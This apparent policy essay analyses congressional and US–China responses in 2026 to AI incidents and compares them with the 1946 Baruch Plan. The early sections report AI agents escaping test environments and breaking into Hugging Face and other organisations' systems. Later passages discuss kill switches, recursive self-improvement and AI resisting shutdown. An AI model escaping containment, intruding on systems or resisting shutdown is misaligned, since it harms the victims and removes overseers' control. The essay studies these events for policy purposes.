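| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Higher, mainly among members who already worked on AI | Warnings of worse to come | Two bills, at least one of them based on an earlier draft |
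| Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, 8–12 September | A surge in both parties | Talk of catastrophe, and open scorn for it | A new agency, a special session, talks with China |
| White House accord, 29 September | Still high | Disagreement over whether companies can police themselves | Voluntary audits |
| Election and aftermath, 3 November to 4 December | High, but shared with a scandal over chips | More mentions of AI that improves itself | Three detailed bills |

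### A roundtable in April

In April, a House subcommittee invited executives and academics to a roundtable on AI. Anthropic had recently announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected customers because it could apparently break into banks, government agencies and large companies. According to AP, nearly every subcommittee member raised a different concern. One asked about federal workers who give chatbots sensitive data, another about pornographic fakes, and a third about models that might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill.

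Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". His question shows he was aware that people spoke of the risk and wanted to hear whether the experts believed in it. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, was more worried about Congress, because he had no faith that it would act. He imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire". Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what districts should do to attract AI companies.

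Some members of both parties were therefore afraid of AI before AI agents attacked anyone that summer, and the July break-in cannot explain all of the fear that followed it.

### From the break-in to the resignation

In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers store and share code. Hundreds of agents coordinated the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and two days later House members introduced two bills. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked about self-improving AI in 2025, wanted developers to keep a "kill switch" for their most powerful systems. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed outside audits and letting the government suspend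 work that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Congressional staff rarely write such bills in two days, and Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft of theirs in June. The July bills are therefore better evidence that lawmakers were already preparing legislation than that they learned from the attack.

A few days later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems three times. In August, House Democrats asked Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, for hearings. In a letter published by Representative Greg Casar's office, they complained that Anthropic had failed to notice the attacks for months and suggested that the incidents "may be the canary in the coal mine". The Next Web pointed out that members of the minority party cannot call a hearing or compel a witness. Johnson had met OpenAI's Sam Altman in June, when Altman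 urged Congress to fund AI testing but not to require approval of models. Johnson called the meeting productive and spoke of a light-touch framework.

Staff of AI companies also made an appeal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". But the fullest press accounts of Congress that September trace the alarm to one researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that he quit the industry on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

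Lawmakers made a burst of proposals the next day, described in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked for urgent talks with China about safeguards and testing. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television that "this is scary stuff". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the attack on Hugging Face, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed it.

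On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to increase their models' abilities more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. Johnson disagreed, saying on television that Congress was less qualified to write rules than the people building the technology, and that an emergency session would make the United States lose the race to China. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

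Some Republicans did not follow the president. On 16 September Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and nine colleagues, three of them Republicans, asked congressional leaders to respond "to these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, also rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted industry to lead its own regulation. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September, at the height of the alarm.

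With the House about to leave for the election campaign, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the vote was "essentially shut". They quoted John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who wanted a kill switch controlled by companies rather than the government. He thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably for the rest of the year.

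### Danger, fault or self-interest

Members who wrote of canaries and warning shots were reasoning from small harms to larger ones. Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, but if a test can escape into one company's computers, a more capable model might reach a hospital or a bank. In its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen drew a narrower lesson that did not depend on predicting future harm. It concluded that voluntary safety commitments were not enough by themselves, because the companies had made them and the attack had happened anyway.

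The main support for a calmer interpretation is OpenAI's explanation that the test had prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking. A sceptic can say that the agents did what they were told, but in the wrong place, and that the remedy is a better-sealed test. Johnson urged lawmakers not to panic and to handle AI as they had handled earlier technologies. The sceptic's argument fairly describes part of what went wrong, but it doesn't explain why the agents' own developer failed to contain them. Anthropic went months without noticing similar faults, which suggests that they can be hard to find, let alone fix.

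Other people suspected that the warnings had political or commercial motives. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated his resignation with non-profit groups that warn about AI. Taylor Budowich, who ran a group supporting Trump's AI policy, called the appeals for government regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to resign was his own. His motives don't affect whether the break-in happened, and OpenAI had confirmed that it did.

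Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason to dismiss them, but a warning is usually more credible when heeding it would ruin the person who gives it than when it would enrich them. His suspicion makes more sense if regulation would hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself, and large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the policy window was open and "we intend to use it". The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI and other companies welcomed oversight in public but had at times warned privately against rules they considered too burdensome.

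Distrust of the companies can also lead to the opposite policy from Trump's. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued in December that Congress had to pass laws because technology executives could not be trusted to police themselves. Cruz held more than one of these views. He found the danger frightening, doubted a man who had warned of it, and said in November that he hoped both parties would find common ground on "catastrophic risk".

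### The same members before and after

Moran is one of the few members who made enough statements about loss of control for us to compare. At the hearing in June 2025, he knew that AI might learn to do its own research, but he looked for a red line to impose on China. His kill-switch bill of July 2026 applied to American companies, and in November he became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation. In December he published an essay arguing that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Moran came to accept controls on American companies but kept the goal of staying ahead, which Nye would call simple learning.

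In 2025 Khanna asked Jack Clark of Anthropic whether some outside checks should be compulsory. After the September appeals he wanted a regulator. By November he was planning a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors with little human involvement. The ban would last until the government had put safeguards in place. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists several other politicians with similar plans.

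Trahan's case is harder to interpret. Her July bill with Obernolte would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers, such as audits and incident reporting. The outline she released in November would keep any state law that protected people better than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. Between the bill and the outline, her party won the House, so she needed fewer Republican votes. Her change on state laws may therefore show only that she could now ask for what she had wanted earlier. The new rules on self-improvement are better evidence of learning, because they address a different danger.

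One of the more precise statements by a senator comes from John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. In a letter, he asked the two candidates for majority leader to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, because AI systems that improved themselves might escape human control (Hickenlooper, 2026). He described a way of losing control and a possible remedy, which Crane's question in April did not. But he did not discuss what China would do if the United States stopped, or how anyone would verify a ban. He was also bargaining, as he had not yet endorsed either candidate and described the next two years as an "audition" for the presidential election.

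Johnson's position hardly changed. He favoured a light touch in June, and on 15 September he said the companies "can self-police". He did take rivalry with China into account, since he thought a moratorium would lose the country its edge. Trump's position changed more, but it is hard to see the changes as learning. He had earlier said he favoured kill switches, then called the danger a hoax, and two weeks later signed an agreement on auditing for it.

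These comparisons cover people who had dealt with AI before or who led their parties. There is no similar record for most of the other 500 or so members of Congress, so it is unclear how much, if anything, they learned.

### What the bills would do

Bills are more informative than speeches because their sponsors have to decide what the law would cover. The table compares five proposals that Congress was discussing at the start of December.

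| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Make developers keep the ability to shut down powerful systems, and let the government order a shutdown | May not cover an attack that starts in a test |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Require independent audits and let the government block dangerous models | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
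| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Relies on outside organisations for testing |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Put government evaluators inside AI companies | Most measures would start after 18 months |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a regulator exists | Courts and regulators would have to decide what counts as superintelligence |

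Lieu and Moran introduced the kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) explains that it covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran had probably settled most of the wording before they knew these details. Even so, a member could vote for the bill mistakenly believing that it covered the attack.

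The draft SAFE AI Act would close much of this gap by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally, as well as before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say it is also the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues contrast this with the vague calls to "do something about AI" of a few months earlier.

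Their contrast is fair when applied to the bills' sponsors. Three or four members and their staff can write a bill that reflects an excellent understanding of how people might lose control of AI, even if the colleagues who will vote on it have read only a one-page summary. The bills also deal mostly with American companies. Hashim and colleagues mention no provision that addresses what happens if these companies must limit the growth of AI abilities but a Chinese developer does not.

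According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria Sanders and Casar proposed for defining superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep running despite human attempts at shutdown. If any one of these were enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face might already qualify, although almost nobody would call them superintelligent. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill in January.

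### Why Congress moved in September

The burst of proposals came the day after Coxon resigned. If the attack on Hugging Face had been enough to alarm Congress, they should have come in late July. The summer recess doesn't explain the delay, because Congress was still away when the proposals came and did not return until five days later. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the *Wall Street Journal* report, thought most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time, and that this got their attention.

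Coxon would probably have had less influence if the attack had not already happened, because a warning that companies cannot control their systems is easier to believe when those systems have just escaped. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited the attack when they announced their Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Wiblin believes that the attacks and the resignation did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. He wants stronger regulation, so he may give too much weight to events that help his case, but the timing supports his view. Nobody can separate the effect of the attack from that of the resignation, because the two happened only once and in that order.

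Much of what the proposals contained came from earlier work. Obernolte and Lieu had led a 24-member House task force, and party leaders welcomed its findings in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Representative Hakeem Jeffries, 2024). In April 2026 the two men introduced a bill that combined more than 20 earlier proposals. In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were revising a bill from 2023. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm argues that Congress usually draws on earlier work when it legislates in a crisis. The American bank rescue of 2008 grew largely out of a three-page proposal that Treasury officials had written months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before a major hack of government systems became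 public.

Those examples fit Kingdon's account of policy windows, but they are all laws that passed, and drafts that never became law are easy to forget. Preparation also can't explain the timing of the September burst. The House task force reported in December 2024, but in the summer of 2026 Representative Ted Lieu could not name "a single law passed this term" by Republican leaders that contained any guardrails on AI, according to his office.

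Election politics gave members a reason to talk about AI, which was unpopular, and let Democrats promise more in November. But voters complained mostly about data centres, prices and jobs. A politician who only wanted to please voters could have talked about electricity bills and never mentioned recursive self-improvement. The number who did mention it suggests that some arguments from researchers and company staff had reached them, even if the election explains why they were so eager to be heard.

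From late October, Congress was also preoccupied with a separate scandal involving Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and a customer suspected of passing restricted chips to China. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. At the start of December, these limits looked more likely to become law than any bill on controlling AI. Their supporters were mainly worried about Chinese access to American technology, an older concern that had little to do with the break-in at Hugging Face.

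### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their systems, but the agreement is voluntary, and Trump presented it as "self-policing". The same day, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a dedicated Senate panel (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

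The accord was modest, and it is weak evidence that Trump had come to understand the danger differently, since he may have wanted to keep Congress from passing something stronger. But his administration did more than his posts would suggest. It had introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models in August, and by December a new White House group called the SI Force had given companies until the end of the year to hire outside auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the approval system in Schiff's bill would largely write into law what the administration already does.

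The American nuclear industry offers a precedent for taking such arrangements seriously. After Three Mile Island, it paid for its own inspection body, which compared plants and put pressure on the worst. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, points out that this body became the model for an international association of plant operators after Chernobyl. The accord might also prove a useful first draft. But the nuclear inspectors worked alongside a government regulator that could close a plant, and the AI auditors do not yet have an equivalent regulator.

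### The five conditions

The incidents met only some of the five conditions that are supposed to help a warning shot lead to an international agreement. Attribution was the clearest, because OpenAI and Anthropic admitted what their models had done, although people still argued about what the behaviour meant. Lawmakers also had proposed solutions in several bills, but no one had shown that an auditor could reliably find a dangerous model or that a kill switch would work on agents that had already escaped their developer's systems.

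Institutions were weaker than in 1986. CAISI could test models, but no international AI body had anything like the staff and standing the IAEA had then. The harm did not cross borders in any way that ordinary people noticed. Interests were only partly aligned. The heads of competing companies asked for a slower pace, but the president and the Speaker resisted one, and the United States and China had agreed only to talk. The five-condition claim would predict no treaty in these circumstances, but so would most other theories after five months, so the case is a poor test of the claim.

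Birkland's idea of a focusing event, which the public and officials learn about at almost the same time, may explain more. The companies investigated their own models before publishing the results, so they could prepare their account first. Coxon's resignation fits Birkland's description better in this respect, because the public and officials read the same posts on the same day.

### Unsettled in early December

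AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement on which ideas could become law. House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give CAISI $100 million a year until 2029. Trahan had rewritten her own version, and Obernolte had not signed on to it. Members also disagreed about whether federal rules should replace state ones.

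Lawmakers had not decided who in Congress should handle the subject either. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues for a single committee of both houses to deal with automated AI research. Some incoming committee chairs lobbied against a select committee in the House because it would take work away from them. Van Hollen supported a joint committee, but on 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader instead of him, and Schumer had not said what he thought of the idea. The choice affects what Congress learns as well as what laws it passes, because knowledge scattered across a dozen committees is easily lost when members leave, while a committee with its own staff can keep it. The new House caucus plans to assess AI incidents for Congress as they happen, but it depends largely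 on its members' contacts in industry and government.

Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so even if they all voted together they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin guesses that only another demonstration at least as shocking as the last would produce such a majority or change Trump's mind. In the meantime, he recommends attaching AI measures to bills the president can hardly refuse, such as the defence budget, and questioning company staff under oath.

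*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists what lawmakers say they will investigate, including Nvidia, government surveillance and Google's dealings with schools. Loss of control over AI will have to compete with these topics for hearing time. The pressure group Irreplaceable has begun a campaign to halt all development of the most advanced AI. It modelled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement, which pushed Reagan into earlier talks.

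If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its present form on the first day of the new session, the government could order an emergency halt almost at once, but most of the other rules would not apply until July 2028. Wiblin thinks companies may be able to fully automate AI research before then, as soon as 2027.

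## Does understanding a danger lead to restraint or to a race?

On 20 November 2026, President Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins", Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) Both remarks make sense if AI could be decisive, because a country that fears a rival's decisive technology has reason to want everyone's work on it controlled, and also to get it first in case control fails. Stimson and Groves had split in the same way over the atomic bomb when they briefed Truman in April 1945.

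### When two frightened states race

Suppose two states, A and B, can each race to build a superintelligence or hold back. On a scale from 0 to 100, each state values winning the race and controlling the result at 100, both holding back at 70, and living under a victorious rival at 20. Losing control of the superintelligence is worth 0 to everyone. These numbers are illustrative.

In the first version, both states think the main danger is haste. A state racing alone can take its time, so its chance of losing control is 10 per cent. If both race, they cut corners and the chance rises to 30 per cent. A lone racer can expect 90 (a 90 per cent chance of 100), and the state that held back 18 (a 90 per cent chance of 20). If both race, each is equally likely to win, which would be worth 60 on average, but the 30 per cent risk of disaster reduces that to 42.

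| Haste is the danger (A's score, B's score) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 70, 70 | 18, 90 |
| A races | 90, 18 | 42, 42 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (90 rather than 70) or races (42 rather than 18). The same is true for B, so both race and score 42, although both would prefer the 70 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Making the two governments more afraid of a two-way race would not easily stop it. Each would still race if the other did, unless it put the chance of disaster in such a race above 70 per cent, and even then it would want to race if it expected the other to hold back.

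In the second version, both states believe that winning is itself dangerous, because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. The chance of disaster is now 60 per cent if one state races and 70 per cent if both do.

| Winning is the danger (A's score, B's score) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 70, 70 | 8, 40 |
| A races | 40, 8 | 18, 18 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. But if B races, A should still race, since a small chance of winning is better than a small chance of surviving under B. So each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that B will hold back.

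If A alone has changed its mind, nothing improves. B still scores the outcomes as in the first table, so it races whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too. The change in belief helps only if it becomes a shared understanding.

Inspection can help even if nobody's beliefs change. In the first version, if inspectors catch A cheating early, B will race too, and A will score 42 instead of 90. A would therefore do better to keep an agreement if inspectors had more than about a 42 per cent chance of catching any cheating in time.

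### The American plan to give up the bomb

American officials tried to solve a problem like this in 1946. Bohr and the Franck Report had called for an approach to Moscow before anyone used the bomb, but Truman made one afterwards. In November 1945 he and the British and Canadian prime ministers proposed that the United Nations control atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed the next month to take part, and in January 1946 the UN created a commission to work out how to do it.

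Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee that drafted the American position. He relied on five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public electricity company. Oppenheimer was one of the five and taught the others the physics. The State Department published their work, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, in March 1946.

The report argued that inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to find out whether engineers were secretly diverting material, and the engineers would always know more than the inspectors. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving safer work to individual countries. Nobody would then have to judge a government's intentions, because a national uranium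 mine would itself break the rules. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would alert everyone else, and its rivals would have plants on their territory too. The United States would hand over its knowledge and its bombs in stages.

The authority's main protection was early warning. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the report as relying on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. The consultants were too optimistic in hoping that chemists could make uranium and plutonium unusable in bombs but still useful as fuel. But they understood the incentives well, and tried to make cheating easy to detect and slow to bring any advantage.

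Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch thought a law without penalties was worthless, so he added guaranteed punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls the speech's proposals revolutionary and its fears accurate.

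Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban. He refused to give up the veto.

Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and surrender its uranium while the Americans kept their bombs until a late stage, and American scientists would still know how to make more. Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs with no inspectors to look for a Soviet project. In July the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. In late December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb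 in 1949.

### Could any plan have worked?

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) found that support for international control was broad but "tenuous and cynical". According to Hatz's summary, they attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. The American record supports much of this. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada hardened opinion in Congress, and in August Congress passed a law that stopped the government from sharing atomic information even with Britain, its wartime partner. On this account, the plan might have had a chance if Washington had, for example, approached Moscow earlier or dropped the fight over the veto.

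The opposing view is that Stalin would have refused any agreement. Two weeks after Hiroshima he ordered a crash programme under Lavrenti Beria, his chief of secret police, and reportedly told his scientists that the American bomb had destroyed the balance of power. David Holloway, who wrote a leading history of the Soviet bomb, thinks Stalin would have wanted his own even if Roosevelt had taken Bohr's advice. Stalin's police state also seems very unlikely to have let foreigners run its mines.

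The evidence about Stalin is strong, because he began his programme ten months before Baruch spoke. But it does not quite prove that no plan could have worked, since nobody offered him one in which the Americans gave up their lead early. Baruch's plan did not offer "both hold back" until its final stage, and before then the Soviet Union would have held back while its rival kept the bomb. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from this that an AI proposal that locks in one country's technological advantage will not look fair to its rivals. Both explanations can be true, since Stalin's ambitions can explain why he refused and Zaidi and Dafoe's account can explain why the Americans offered something so easy to refuse.

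Even a few years of serious discussion was remarkable. In an extract in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Zaidi and Dafoe say that radical proposals become possible when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics already seems to be in crisis. They add that people had seen what the bomb did to cities, and that future technologies may not do such visible harm before governments try to control them.

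### Threats to the nation and threats to humanity

Political scientists use "securitisation" to mean persuading an audience that a danger threatens its survival and so justifies measures that normal politics would not allow. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea in *Security* (1998). Securitisation depends on what the audience accepts, so people can securitise a minor danger and ignore a grave one.

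Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why governments so seldom act together against dangers to all humanity. He called this macrosecuritisation failure, and the international control of atomic energy was one of his main cases. Leaders can present such a danger as a threat to humanity, which countries must control together, or as a threat to the nation, which must get ahead of its rival. Sears argued that the national story tends to prevail when great powers are rivals. It also has a practical advantage, because armies, intelligence services and voters all press leaders to protect the nation, and nobody with comparable power speaks for humanity. Trump and Speaker Johnson used the national story in September 2026, when they answered warnings about AI by appealing to the race with China.

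Scholars have since extended Sears's argument to explain why governments keep dangerous technologies once they have them. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's survival. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most leaders agreed, they had built alliances, industries and military plans around nuclear weapons. This is the Collingridge dilemma, made worse because a government that gives up an established weapon must also worry about rivals that keep theirs.

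Nuclear weapons may also be hard to give up because their benefits seem to outweigh their dangers in any particular year. They may make major wars rarer but the worst war far more destructive. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, it would be about 63 per cent over a century, but a president who served for eight years would probably never see one. Voters do little to correct this. In 1986 Howard Schuman and colleagues reported that many Americans feared nuclear war but did not name it as one of the country's main problems, because it seemed distant and beyond their control.

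Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to advanced AI development, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung makes them much richer, except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. The comparison assumes that no warning comes before the last rung. If AI systems fail in smaller ways first, as they did in the summer of 2026, the companies have some chance to stop.

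Securitisation is not always needed, and it can do harm. Governments protected the ozone layer mostly through ordinary regulation. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 because his advisers had concluded that the weapons added little to a country with nuclear weapons and might help poorer enemies. A treaty followed in 1972, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale. Advocates who frighten leaders about AI cannot be sure what the leaders will conclude. A president convinced that AI threatens the nation's survival may use emergency powers to build it in secret or to bomb a rival's data centres.

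### How Chinese officials describe the danger

The public record contradicts Mahnken's suspicion, voiced at the 2025 hearing, that nobody in China was discussing the risks of AI. China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might in future acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition between countries over AI would become a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

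Prominent Chinese scientists have said similar things for longer. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could pose a risk of human extinction. In Beijing in March 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers joined Hinton and Bengio in a statement that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In November 2026, some members of Congress wanted to ban a similar process, recursive self-improvement.

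It is harder to know what China's leaders believe. A standards committee does not set national strategy, and scientists who attend international meetings may be unusually worried. In a 2017 plan, China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in a 2025 plan it aimed to spread AI through most of the economy by the same year. Chinese leaders can sincerely want AI under human control while assuming, like Bessent and Johnson, that their own country can develop it safely.

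Beijing's proposals for international rules serve its interests too. In *China, la gobernanza de la IA y la pulseada de siempre*, Capotondo describes Xi's campaign since 2023 for global AI governance with a larger role for developing countries. In July 2026 Xi announced a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement. This gives China influence over the rules, much as the Baruch Plan would have preserved American influence, but governments often propose useful rules that also serve their own interests.

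Chinese officials have their own reason to doubt American sincerity, because some of the Americans who warn most loudly about AI also want to stop China from buying advanced chips. Anthropic's leaders, for instance, have called for both stricter chip controls and slower AI development. Officials in Beijing could interpret this as a request that China stay behind permanently.

### The dialogue that began in September 2026

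China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited the White House. In the Chinese account, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), he proposed continuing the dialogue and working together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump was reluctant to accept new limits because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

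Even so, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements side by side. The statements are almost identical, but the White House wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but it did not adopt it.

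On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who leads the talks, said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned their interests would not always align. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

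The channel could help in a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency, whose players could not tell an escaped AI from a Chinese attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who expects an alert when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Even with such reporting, Washington could not have told Beijing about the break-ins by Anthropic's models until the company noticed them, months later.

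A warning must also be believable. A government that had launched a deliberate attack would have good reason to call it an accident, so one whose AI really had attacked by accident might have to prove it by handing over records of what the AI did, which could reveal how the system works. The Cold War communications link had a similar weakness, though it still let leaders ask each other what had happened.

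Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account did not mention military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also notes that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to leave decisions about nuclear weapons to humans. Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 agreement, but nobody has said whether a commander must approve each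 strike or only the whole operation.

Competition continued during the talks. An American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the presidents met, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department helped write the rule. China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, and analysts quoted by AsiaOne expect more ceremony than progress.

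Washington and Beijing are therefore both aware that AI could escape human control, and each has heard the other say so. This goes further than Bletchley, because the leaders themselves have now said it. But both versions of the payoff example assume that everyone dreads a loss of control, and the two governments have not agreed that winning the race would be dangerous. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared that nobody could win a nuclear war, whereas Trump says that whoever wins in AI wins. The incident channel resembles the superpowers' early agreements on accidents, which were useful but left each side's goals unchanged.

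### The case for getting there first

People who want to race may understand the danger. Their best argument is that a large lead gives a state time. In the first payoff table, a state racing alone runs a third of the risk of two states racing together, because it can test its systems and wait. Hatz reports that a model by Stafford and colleagues also found closely matched competitors especially dangerous. On this view, chip controls that slow China down could make AI safer for everyone, and a cautious American government that stopped would leave the decision to someone less careful.

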